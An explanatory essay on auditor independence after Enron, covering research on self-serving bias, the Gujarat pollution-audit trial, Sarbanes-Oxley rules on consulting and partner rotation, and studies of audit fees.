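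The researchers then tried to get rid of the bias. They paid participants for accurate predictions and had them write essays arguing the other side's case, but neither made a measurable difference. When the researchers explained the bias and tested participants' understanding of it, participants expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. When roles were assigned only after participants had read the papers, the bias shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly. Most of the bias had apparently arisen while participants were reading the papers, already knowing which side they were on.

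The participants were playing litigants, though, who are supposed to take sides. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore later gave 139 auditors five ambiguous accounting cases each, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. Half were to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that another firm doing business with it had. The auditors who imagined working for the company were 30 per cent more likely to find that its figures complied with accounting rules, although they had no real client to lose. We can't infer from this how many real audit opinions are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases and no colleague or court would be checking the answers.

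*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) also found that people's judgements favoured the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said. Steven Salterio and Christopher Koch gave a problematic case to 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing opinions. Newswise reported that those who felt more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. This is weaker evidence that affinity causes leniency, because auditors who are lenient by temperament may also like their clients more.

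Audits have other features that make bias easier. An auditor knows the client's staff, who would suffer at once from a negative opinion, but cannot name the investors who would lose money later. Accounting rules often allow more than one answer. Management proposes the figures, and the auditor only accepts or rejects them. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

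Moore and colleagues also suggest how unintentional bias might turn into deliberate silence. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes a little too far, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it, and by the fourth they are both covering it up. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, though Andersen's handling of the Raptors would fit it.

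Penalties deter auditors who suspect they are doing wrong, but have little effect on those who believe the accounts are right. An auditor who is hiding a misstatement may put the chance of exposure at 10 per cent. Raising the loss on exposure from $100 million to $300 million then raises the expected cost of silence from $10 million to $30 million, well above the $12.3 million the client is worth. An auditor who believes the accounts are right may put the chance of trouble at 0.1 per cent, so the same increase raises the expected cost from $0.1 million to $0.3 million, still far less than the client is worth.

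Penalties can still help indirectly. An audit firm's leaders can foresee that partners will favour their own clients, even if the partners themselves cannot. Heavy penalties give the leaders a reason to have somebody with less at stake check the partners' work. Andersen employed such reviewers in its Professional Standards Group, but let the partners in Houston overrule them.

Disclosure depends on investors to correct for the bias. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people find it hard to discount advice even when they know the adviser has an interest in it. Some advisers give more biased advice after disclosing the conflict, perhaps because they feel they have given fair warning. Enron's investors could look up what the company paid Andersen in 2000, but they could not tell from the fees which figures to distrust or by how much.

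In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of relying on training and sanctions. I doubt the experiments are strong enough evidence for that. They show that taking a side shifts people's judgements on average in unclear cases, but not that every paid auditor is biased or that nobody else in the firm could catch the error.

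### Reputation and lawsuits

Defenders of client payment reply that an audit firm has little to sell except its credibility, so a firm known for approving anything would soon have nothing to offer an honest client. Investors can also sue. After the drugstore chain Phar-Mor overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, a jury found its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to a group of investors on fraud charges. Another jury held the auditors of the failed company MiniScribe liable for $200 million. Congress weakened the threat of such suits in 1995 by making defendants in securities cases generally responsible for only their own share of the losses instead of the whole.

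Quasi-rents can make auditors more honest as well as less. A firm that earns them from many clients has more to lose if its reputation suffers. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each worth $12.3 million to it, and being caught in a dishonest audit of one would drive away ten others. It would lose $123 million before paying any damages. A firm with two such clients has only $12.3 million of other business to lose. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, therefore treats the spread of an auditor's fees across clients as the key private safeguard of audit quality.

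*Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with the clients that mattered most to their local office, the opposite of what one would expect if dependence on fees were the stronger influence. Among companies that might be in financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive. Larger clients also reported smaller accruals, the parts of profit that have not yet arrived as cash and that managers can most easily adjust. The study interprets these results as auditors protecting their reputations. The results are good evidence about offices in general, but an average can hide one exceptional client such as Enron.

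Andersen's collapse looked like a natural test of whether investors care about an auditor's reputation. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) examined the share prices of Andersen's other clients in the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. The shares fell, and they inferred that investors thought less of Andersen's audits. *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (Vanderbilt University, 2002) put the average loss at 2 per cent of a company's market value, or $37.1 million, and the average for clients of Andersen's Houston office at 4 per cent.

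*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) offers an explanation that doesn't require any loss of reputation. The price of oil had dropped sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other big firms. These two facts could explain why the share prices of Andersen's clients fell more, and why the falls were even larger in Houston.

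*Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* examined a later date, 14 March 2002, and found that the shares of Andersen's clients fell on news of the criminal charge. But the charge threatened Andersen's survival, so investors may have been worried about having to change auditors rather than about the quality of past audits. The share prices are therefore weaker evidence for the reputation argument than they first seemed. Andersen had its whole business to lose, but its partners still approved Enron's accounts. However, nobody can count the bad accounts that auditors have refused to sign for fear of a similar collapse.

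Andersen's end may also have made its surviving rivals safer. Four firms were left to audit nearly all large US companies, and the loss of another would have left some companies with hardly any choice of auditor. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. It agreed to pay $456 million, and the Justice Department deferred its prosecution of the firm. The case concerned tax, not auditing, but many observers concluded that the government would not risk destroying another large audit firm. If auditors believe this, they have less to fear from exposure. In the earlier example, if the loss on exposure is halved to $50 million, silence is profitable when the chance of exposure is below about 25 per cent, double the previous threshold.

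### A randomised trial with pollution auditors

Almost every listed company pays its own auditor, so researchers have few other arrangements to compare. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) created a different one for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court order had required the state's more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under the existing rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports.

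Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator in two heavily polluted regions. They put 233 plants into a reformed system at random and left 240 under the old one. Over two years, the reform changed four things:

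- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
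- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The results for particulates, a form of air pollution, show how the auditors had been cheating. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking too good.

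| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported fewer plants within the limits under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

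About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions independently and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator acted. It seldom cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for being slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps in more than 70 per cent of the cases it acted on where readings were above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

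Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their trial does not show how much of the effect came from no longer having plants pay their auditors. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail alone. For instance, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor if it could still choose its own. They do have some evidence on the effect of the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so the bonus was not randomly assigned.

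The trial is the best evidence that auditors report differently when their clients no longer choose and pay them, provided that somebody also checks their work. The result is harder to apply to company accounts because much in them is a matter of opinion, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. The Gujarat auditors were also inventing readings, so the reform reduced deliberate misreporting of the kind DeAngelo described. We do not know how much it would reduce bias that auditors do not notice.

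### When credit rating agencies began charging borrowers

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The large US agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose, mainly for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or that carried more risk.

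Standard & Poor's chose when to change, so this was not an experiment. But both agencies rated the same bonds in the same economy, which rules out many other explanations.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts that banks sold in slices. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff who dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

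These findings make it more plausible that being paid by the client biases company audits. But a rating agency's leniency is easier to see, because the agency can raise a bond's rating by one grade. Nearly all large companies get the same clean opinion, so an auditor's leniency would be hidden in the figures behind that opinion.

### The audit committee and other ways to pay

Congress left the company paying for its audit, but Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the board's audit committee in charge of dealing with the auditor. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee, oversees the audit and settles disagreements between the auditor and management over the accounts. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it in other ways. The company must give the committee the money it needs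 for the audit and for its own advisers. Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply.

In terms of DeAngelo's condition, section 301 should make an auditor who objects to management's figures less likely to be dismissed, because management no longer makes that decision. The section would also have removed a conflict at Enron, which paid one member of its audit committee, the British politician John Wakeham, $6,000 a month for consulting. But the committee's other members also received the auditors' warnings and did not act on them. Directors who owe management nothing can still depend on it for most of their information, and they may fear being embarrassed by a restatement.

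Audit committees seem to have become stronger since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but without gaining full control over hiring and dismissing auditors. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described committees as much more active and knowledgeable than before, but in many cases still saw management as the main influence on these decisions. Interviews with auditors cannot establish how common this is, but auditors know from experience whom they have to persuade to win the work.

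Moore and colleagues wanted Congress to go further and bar companies from dismissing an auditor during a fixed term of perhaps five years. They also discuss a 2002 proposal by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen. Instead of buying audits, companies would buy insurance against investors' losses from false accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. An insurer that expects to pay for errors has good reason to want a strict audit, and a high premium would warn investors about the company. But insurers would be unlikely to cover losses as large as Enron's, and investors would have no protection above the policy's limit. A company could also look for a lenient insurer. And once false accounts are published, an insurer may prefer that nobody discovers that they are false, because discovery leads to claims.

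Stock exchanges could appoint the auditors instead and recover the cost through listing fees. Managers would then have no direct say over an auditor's income. But exchanges compete for listings and earn money from them. An exchange known for appointing strict auditors might lose companies to a rival, so it would have a financial reason to prefer lenient ones.

The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a levy on all listed companies, from which a public body would pay the auditors it assigned. No company could then reward or punish its own auditor, and collecting the money would be fairly easy, since listed companies already pay a levy to fund the PCAOB. Choosing auditors well would be harder. Officials who assign auditors do not suffer the consequences of a slow or incompetent audit, and audit firms would have a strong reason to lobby them. Frequent reassignment would also waste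 what auditors have learned about a company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments would, however, give auditors more time to grow close to the people who prepare the accounts.

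## When the auditor also sells advice

Taking away a company's control of the audit fee would achieve little if the company could still reward its auditor with consulting contracts. Non-audit services are anything besides the audit that an audit firm sells to a company it audits. They can harm independence by giving the auditor more to lose if it displeases the client, and some also lead to self-review. A cap on fees for these services would reduce the money at stake without preventing self-review, while a ban on the services that lead to self-review would still let the firm earn as much as it could from the rest.

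Suppose an audit firm designs the system that records a client's sales. The next year, its auditors must decide whether the system counts sales correctly. If they find a fault, they embarrass their colleagues and may expose the firm to a claim for bad work. This conflict would exist even if the firm had designed the system for free.

When an audit firm also prepares a client's tax return, the main threat to its independence is the extra income. The return goes to the tax authority, and preparing it mostly means applying tax rules to figures the company already has. The firm still reviews some of its own work, because the accounts it audits include an estimate of the tax the company owes. This self-review becomes a serious problem if the firm also devised a scheme to reduce the tax, because its auditors must then judge whether the tax authority is likely to accept the scheme.

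If the firm advises an unrelated company instead, neither harm affects the audit, because the audited client cannot take that work away and the auditors never have to examine it. A firm with a large consulting business may still put its best people and most of its attention there.

### The fight over consulting in 2000

Consulting and similar services brought in 13 per cent of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981. By 1999 they brought in about half, or more than $15 billion a year in the United States, according to the SEC's 2000 release. The profession's national institute had published a guide called *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors to become business advisers to their audit clients and acknowledged that such an adviser is "a client advocate".

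Most of this money came from companies that the firms did not audit. Consulting for listed audit clients made up only 10 per cent of the five largest firms' revenue, and almost three-quarters of those clients bought none. But while no more than 1.5 per cent of clients paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit in any year until 1997, that share reached 4.6 per cent in 1999.

In May 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt warned that auditors might go easy on a company while their firm was seeking a consulting contract from it (Los Angeles Times, *SEC Will Consider Rules to Curb Conflicts of Interest by Auditors*). *The Push for Auditor Independence* (Palmrose and Saul, 2001) reports that the SEC first tried to persuade all five large accounting firms to give up consulting. When that failed, it proposed a rule in June that would have barred auditors from selling ten kinds of service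 to their audit clients.

Members of Congress began objecting before the SEC published the proposal. In April three Republican leaders of the House Commerce Committee, Tom Bliley, Michael Oxley and Billy Tauzin, sent Levitt 16 questions, which appear in *letter from house commerce committee* from the US public television documentary series Frontline. They asked what evidence he had that consulting made auditors less independent, and whether there was any official finding that it had caused a specific audit failure. They gave him two weeks to reply and said his answers would help them decide whether to hold hearings on the SEC's oversight of accountants. Levitt told Frontline that he took the letter as a threat to the SEC's independence. In a July 2000 letter kept by the SEC Historical Society (2000), House members called the 75-day comment period "unacceptably rushed".

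Capital News Service's *Mikulski, Sarbanes Sent Letters Questioning Restrictions on Accounting Firms* (2002) reported that two Democratic senators, including Paul Sarbanes, had also questioned the limits. Both men the 2002 act is named after had therefore challenged the SEC on consulting before Enron failed. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to Levitt against the rule in September 2000. Frontline later reported that David Duncan, the lead partner on Enron's audit, had secretly helped write the letter.

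In one of the serious objections, the firms pointed out that companies already paid their auditors, a conflict of interest Congress had accepted in the 1930s, and asked why consulting fees should be any worse. The SEC replied that Congress had tolerated that conflict because the only way to avoid it was to replace private auditors, and that this did not mean Congress approved of every other conflict.

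The firms also said that nobody had shown that consulting made audits worse. The SEC answered that an independence rule has to prevent harm, and that asking for proof of a failed audit each time was like asking for proof that every breach of a fire code causes a catastrophic fire. It added that such proof would be hard to find. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, testified that in most of his cases involving auditors it was impossible to tell whether money had influenced the audit opinion. That difficulty is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but the comparison with fire codes assumes that consulting was dangerous, which was the point in dispute. People already know that blocked exits and bad wiring are dangerous, whereas the SEC had little evidence of how dangerous consulting was.

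In October 2000 Levitt asked Congress not to intervene, in a letter that the SEC (2000) published the next day. He wrote that PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young had suggested constructive changes to the rule. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political donations, credits Tauzin with brokering the final deal between the SEC and the firms. The SEC adopted a weaker rule in November:

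- Audit firms could still design a client's financial information systems, provided that the client's managers accepted responsibility for internal controls in writing, made all the management decisions and judged the results themselves.
- They could do up to 40 per cent of a client's internal audit work on financial matters, and all of it if the client had less than $200 million in assets.
- They could still act as expert witnesses for clients, which the SEC had proposed to ban.
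- Companies had to disclose what they paid their auditor for the audit, for information systems and for everything else, and whether the audit committee had considered if the other work was compatible with independence.

The SEC had considered banning all non-audit services, which it said would give the greatest assurance of independence. It also considered relying on disclosure alone, but rejected this because disclosure could not "cure" a lack of independence. Yet it relied heavily on disclosure for the largest information systems contracts.

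Levitt later told Frontline that he would not make the same compromise again. The SEC had given the firms until 5 August 2002 to comply with the limit on internal audit work, but President Bush signed a stricter ban into law six days earlier.

### What auditors may no longer sell

In early 2002 Levitt took the same proposal to the Senate, where one member's only question was how completely vindicated he felt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Renewed Call to Redo Accounting*. Sarbanes then sponsored a bill that restricted consulting more tightly than the bill the House had passed, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC May Propose Rule to Limit Consulting Work by Auditors* reported in July.

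Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from selling specified services to a listed company while auditing it. In 2003, the SEC wrote detailed rules for these services and removed most of the exceptions that the firms had won in 2000, including those for information systems and internal audit.

| Service the auditor may not sell to an audit client | Main threat | How the threat arises |
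|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Self-review | The firm would audit records that it kept |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | Self-review | Auditors would test figures from their own firm's system |
| Valuations and fairness opinions (on whether the price in a deal is fair) | Self-review | A firm that valued an asset in June is unlikely to dispute the value in December |
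| Actuarial services | Self-review | The firm would audit its own estimates of insurance claims and similar debts |
| Internal audit | Self-review | Auditors would rely on controls that their colleagues had checked |
| Acting as a manager or director | Self-review | The firm would judge the results of its own decisions |
| Recruiting senior staff | Self-review | Auditors would hesitate to criticise a finance chief whom their firm had picked |
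| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Self-interest and advocacy | The firm would gain from promoting the client's shares |
| Legal services | Advocacy | A lawyer has to advance the client's interests |
| Expert services unrelated to the audit | Advocacy | The firm would argue the client's case in a dispute |

The SEC allows the first five services only if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditors will not have to examine the results. An audit firm could, for example, do a valuation that never affects the client's accounts. Congress also let the PCAOB add to the list. In 2005 the PCAOB barred auditors from charging audit clients fees that depend on a result, from selling them aggressive tax schemes, and from doing personal tax work for executives who oversee the accounts.

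Under section 202, the company's audit committee must approve any other service in advance, including ordinary tax work. The committee can approve each job or set a detailed policy for particular services. It can delegate the decision to one of its independent members, but not to management. Work that nobody recognised as a non-audit service at the time is exempt from advance approval if it comes to no more than 5 per cent of what the company pays the auditor that year and the committee approves it before the audit ends. Companies now disclose their auditor's fees in four categories: audit, audit-related, tax and all other.

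Congress dealt with self-review and advocacy by banning services, but mostly left audit committees to control how much auditors earn from permitted work. Under the SEC's 2003 rules, an audit partner loses independence if paid for selling the client anything besides audit work. The European Union went further in 2014 by capping fees for permitted non-audit services to banks, insurers and listed companies at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

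If these rules had applied at Enron, Andersen could not have taken over its internal audit, and Duncan could not have earned a bonus for selling it consulting. Andersen's advice on the Raptors is a harder case. Companies may still consult their auditors about how to account for a deal, and the SEC counts this as audit-related work. Helping to design the deal would probably have broken the SEC's general principle against auditing one's own work, but someone would have had to notice when the advice became design work. Enron's audit committee probably would not have objected, since its members found Andersen's early involvement reassuring. The question still comes up. In July 2026 the Center for Audit Quality reported that the SEC's accountants were being consulted about transactions structured to produce a particular accounting result.

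### What the studies of fees found

From 2001, the SEC's disclosure rule gave researchers fee data on thousands of companies. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson made the first influential use of it in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), which covered about 3,000 companies. They looked for two signs that managers were adjusting profits: profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and unusually large accruals.

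Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and equipment. If a company reports accruals of $20 million and the estimate is $12 million, they treat the other $8 million as discretionary, meaning managers may have chosen it. Frankel and his colleagues found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and more often met forecasts exactly or beat them narrowly. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed the opposite pattern. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

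Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew repeated the analysis with a similar sample in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). They adjusted the estimate of normal accruals for how well each company was performing, because fast-growing or struggling companies have unusual accruals for ordinary business reasons. The link between non-audit fees and unusual accruals then largely disappeared. The remaining link was mainly with accruals that reduced profit, but auditors who let managers exaggerate profits would be expected to allow accruals that increased it. They also found no reliable link between non-audit fees and meeting forecasts.

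Other researchers used different measures. Hyeesoo Chung and Sanjay Kallapur (2003) calculated the share of revenue that each of 1,871 clients brought to its audit firm and local office, a more direct measure of the auditor's financial dependence on the client. They found no significant relation between that share and unusual accruals. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found that, among companies in financial distress, auditors who earned large non-audit fees were no less likely than others to warn that the company might not survive. David Larcker and Scott Richardson (2004) did find the original link in their full sample, but it came from only about 8.5 per cent of the companies. Non-audit fees may therefore do harm in a minority of cases that an average hides.

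*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), by William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, is the most useful of these studies for judging section 201 because it separates the types of non-audit service. The researchers obtained detailed fee records from audit firms and compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. A restatement is better evidence of a bad audit than a large accrual, because the company admits that its published accounts were wrong.

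| Service bought from the auditor | Relation with restatements |
|---|---|
| Information systems design | No significant increase |
| Internal audit | No significant increase |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified other services | Some increase |

Congress had banned the first two services and allowed tax work, so these results support allowing tax work more than they support the bans. They do not prove that the banned services were harmless. Few companies bought them, which makes a modest effect hard to detect, and an auditor reluctant to criticise its own firm's system may also leave errors that nobody corrects. Palmrose had argued publicly against the SEC's rule and held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers. Both are reasons to examine the study closely, though its finding on unspecified services did not favour the firms.

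These researchers all measured what auditors had already earned, but an auditor hoping for a large contract next year also has a reason to please the client now. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne tested this in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014). They found signs of weaker audits at companies that were likely to buy more from their auditor later and then did. The pattern appeared only before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, perhaps because the act reduced what auditors could hope to sell. But much else in auditing changed in 2002, and this is only one study, while several others found nothing.

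### Why fee ratios are a weak test

Many of these studies used the ratio of non-audit fees to total fees, which journalists and investors also use because it is easy to calculate. The ratio measures neither harm well. An example with two invented companies, whose auditors work from offices of the same size, shows why.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $1 million | $8 million |
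| Other fees | $2 million, for tax returns | $4 million, for designing the accounting system |
| Non-audit share of fees | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the office's $100 million revenue | 3% | 12% |

Company B matters four times as much to its auditor's office as Company A does to its own auditor's office, and Company B's auditor is checking its own firm's system. Yet Company A looks worse on the ratio. The ratio also rises if an auditor cuts the price of the audit, even if the company buys no more advice.

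The first disclosures could make a company seem to buy a great deal of consulting when it had bought hardly any. Palmrose and Saul point out that "all other" fees included tax work and tasks close to auditing, such as checking the documents for a share issue or auditing the staff pension plan. The same problem affects the $27 million that Enron paid Andersen for other work. Such errors make a real effect harder to find, so the weak results in the early studies are only moderate evidence that consulting was safe.

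### The case that advice improves audits

An accountant who has helped a company with its taxes or computer systems may understand the business better and know where mistakes are likely. In 2000, a panel set up at the SEC's request, whose members included Palmrose and Saul, examined a large sample of audits and found no case in which other services had damaged the audit. The panel judged that these services had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the cases where the firm had also provided them. Some fraud investigators told the SEC that better communication between consultants and auditors might have exposed certain frauds.

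The SEC answered that this argument, taken to its limit, implied that auditors should keep the client's books, since nobody would then know them better. It also doubted that consultants passed on much of what they learned, and quoted the general counsel of Andersen Consulting as saying that there was no meaningful crossover of staff between the two sides. Auditors could gain technical skills by advising companies they did not audit. Most of the large firms' listed clients bought no consulting from them, so the firms could hardly claim that a good audit required it.

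These replies weaken the claim that auditors need to sell consulting, but they don't show that every service should be banned. Tax work may teach auditors something useful, which would fit the finding that companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, although careful companies may simply prefer to use one firm for both. Tax specialists usually help with the audit anyway, because the tax charge is often among the hardest figures to check. Both the benefit and the risk of auditors reviewing their own work are likely to be greatest where the service overlaps with the audit.

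### Consulting and private equity since the act

The act did not make the large firms give up consulting. Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers sold most of their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, but later built new ones. The four largest firms each now earn well under half of their worldwide revenue from auditing. They sell advice mainly to companies they do not audit, which the SEC has always allowed.

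This arrangement keeps most of the conflict out of individual audits, but it limits the firms' growth. They cannot sell the banned services to any listed company they audit, and the SEC also bars them from going into business with such a company, for instance by selling software and advice together. In 2022 EY, formerly Ernst & Young, announced a plan to turn its consulting arm and much of its tax practice into a separate listed company. Its consultants could then have worked freely with technology companies that EY audits. EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after the leaders of its US firm rejected it. They had quarrelled over how to divide the tax practice, partly because the auditors wanted to keep the tax specialists who helped them.

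Private equity funds, which buy businesses to improve and resell them, have invested in many accounting firms below the largest four. TowerBrook bought into EisnerAmper in 2021, and a group led by New Mountain Capital invested in Grant Thornton's US business in 2024. State laws generally require licensed accountants to control an audit firm, so the investors buy the tax and consulting business. The accountants keep a separate audit firm, which rents its staff and offices from that business. The SEC described an early version of this structure in its 2000 release, where it wrote of a "shell" audit firm.

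An outside owner can create conflicts unrelated to selling advice to a client. The fund may own or lend to companies that the firm audits, and the firm has to track all these holdings as they change. Investors who hope to sell in five years may also push for growth in consulting and for cheaper audits. There is little evidence yet on whether outside ownership has made audits worse. In an interview quoted in The Dig's *Auditor independence*, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that some smaller firms owned by private equity were giving up audits of listed companies as too expensive, which leaves companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

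Private equity funds also own companies that need audits. In 2020 the SEC made it easier for an accounting firm to audit one of a fund's companies while consulting for another. The second company no longer counts as an audit client unless both companies are material to the fund. The SEC said the old rules had covered some relationships that did not necessarily affect an auditor's objectivity. It did not change its tests for non-audit services, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC amends certain auditor independence requirements*.

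Hohl's current review could eventually reach those tests. He plans to update the staff guidance first, then work with the PCAOB to align its rules with the SEC's, and then perhaps reconsider SEC rules that seem out of date. He does not expect a proposal before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality. Bloomberg Law reported that he wants the PCAOB to revise or rescind temporary ethics rules that it adopted more than 20 years ago and that now conflict with newer ones.

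The SEC has also been recruiting for a new enforcement group on auditing that will cover auditor independence, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. It is hiring despite an 18 per cent cut in its own staff and after approving large cuts to the PCAOB's budget. The SEC's chief enforcement accountant said the group would look for fundamental failures, such as an audit without the required second reviewer, and did not expect it to second-guess auditors' judgements. The group could readily catch a firm that sold a banned service, but it would be less likely to catch a firm that went easy on a client in the hope of selling it a permitted service.

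## Replacing the partner or the firm

Long or close acquaintance can make an auditor too trusting. This threat, called familiarity, does not depend on who pays for the audit. Even if a public fund paid, a partner who had worked with the same finance chief for 15 years would probably accept the chief's word more readily than a stranger's. The partner may also be reluctant to question accounts that he approved in earlier years.

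Replacing an auditor may make it more likely that a problem is reported once found, but less likely that it is found at all, because a new auditor does not yet know which warehouse miscounts its stock or which manager's forecasts are always too optimistic. She may also notice things that her predecessor had stopped looking at. Less knowledge is lost when one partner leaves and the rest of the team stays than when the company replaces the whole firm. In 2002 Congress required audit firms to rotate partners and ordered a study of whether companies should have to rotate firms.

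### New partners at the same firm

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the lead partner's work, has done that job for the company in each of the five previous years. The act did not set how long these partners must then stay away, and the SEC chose five years. Other partners with a large part in the audit, such as one who leads the audit of a major subsidiary, may serve for seven years and must then leave for two. The SEC also exempted some small firms from the requirement, since a firm with only a few partners may have nobody to take over.

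A partner who moves to another firm and keeps auditing the same company does not restart the count of years. SEC staff considered such a case in answers from August 2003, reproduced in PwC (2003). The partner's earlier service counted, so he could serve only two more years as lead partner before he had to stay off the audit for five. The question mattered because many Andersen partners had recently taken clients with them to other firms.

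The profession already required lead partners to rotate off an audit after seven years and then stay off the audit for two years. Congress cut the limit to five years, but this would have made little difference at Enron. David Duncan had led the work there only since 1997, so he could have stayed until the company failed.

Section 206 deals with auditors who take jobs at the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the year before the current audit began. A former colleague in that position knows how the auditors plan their tests, and the auditors may find it hard to challenge a friend. According to FindLaw, the SEC's rule covers the lead and reviewing partners and any other team member who worked more than ten hours on the audit.

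The wait can be longer than a year because the firm has to complete a full annual audit without that person. Suppose a company files its accounts every 1 March. An auditor who last worked on its audit in January 2025 could become its finance chief on 2 March 2026 without her firm losing the client. If she had also worked on the next audit in April 2025, she would have to wait until March 2027. She could take the job earlier, but her firm would then have to give up the audit. The rule would not have applied to Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen for Enron in 1991. It also does not stop an auditor from being lenient now in the hope of getting a job with the client in a few years.

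The following timeline shows one company over 12 years. It pays $10 million a year for its audit, and everyone stays as long as the rules allow.

| | Years 1 to 12 |
|---|---|
| Lead partner | Adams in years 1–5, Baker in years 6–10, Adams again from year 11 |
| Reviewing partner | Clark in years 1–3 (after two earlier years), Davis in years 4–8, Evans in years 9–12 |
| Partner for a large subsidiary | Ford in years 1–7, Grant in years 8–9, Ford again from year 10 |
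| Audit firm | The same firm throughout |
| Audit fees | $10 million every year, $120 million in all |

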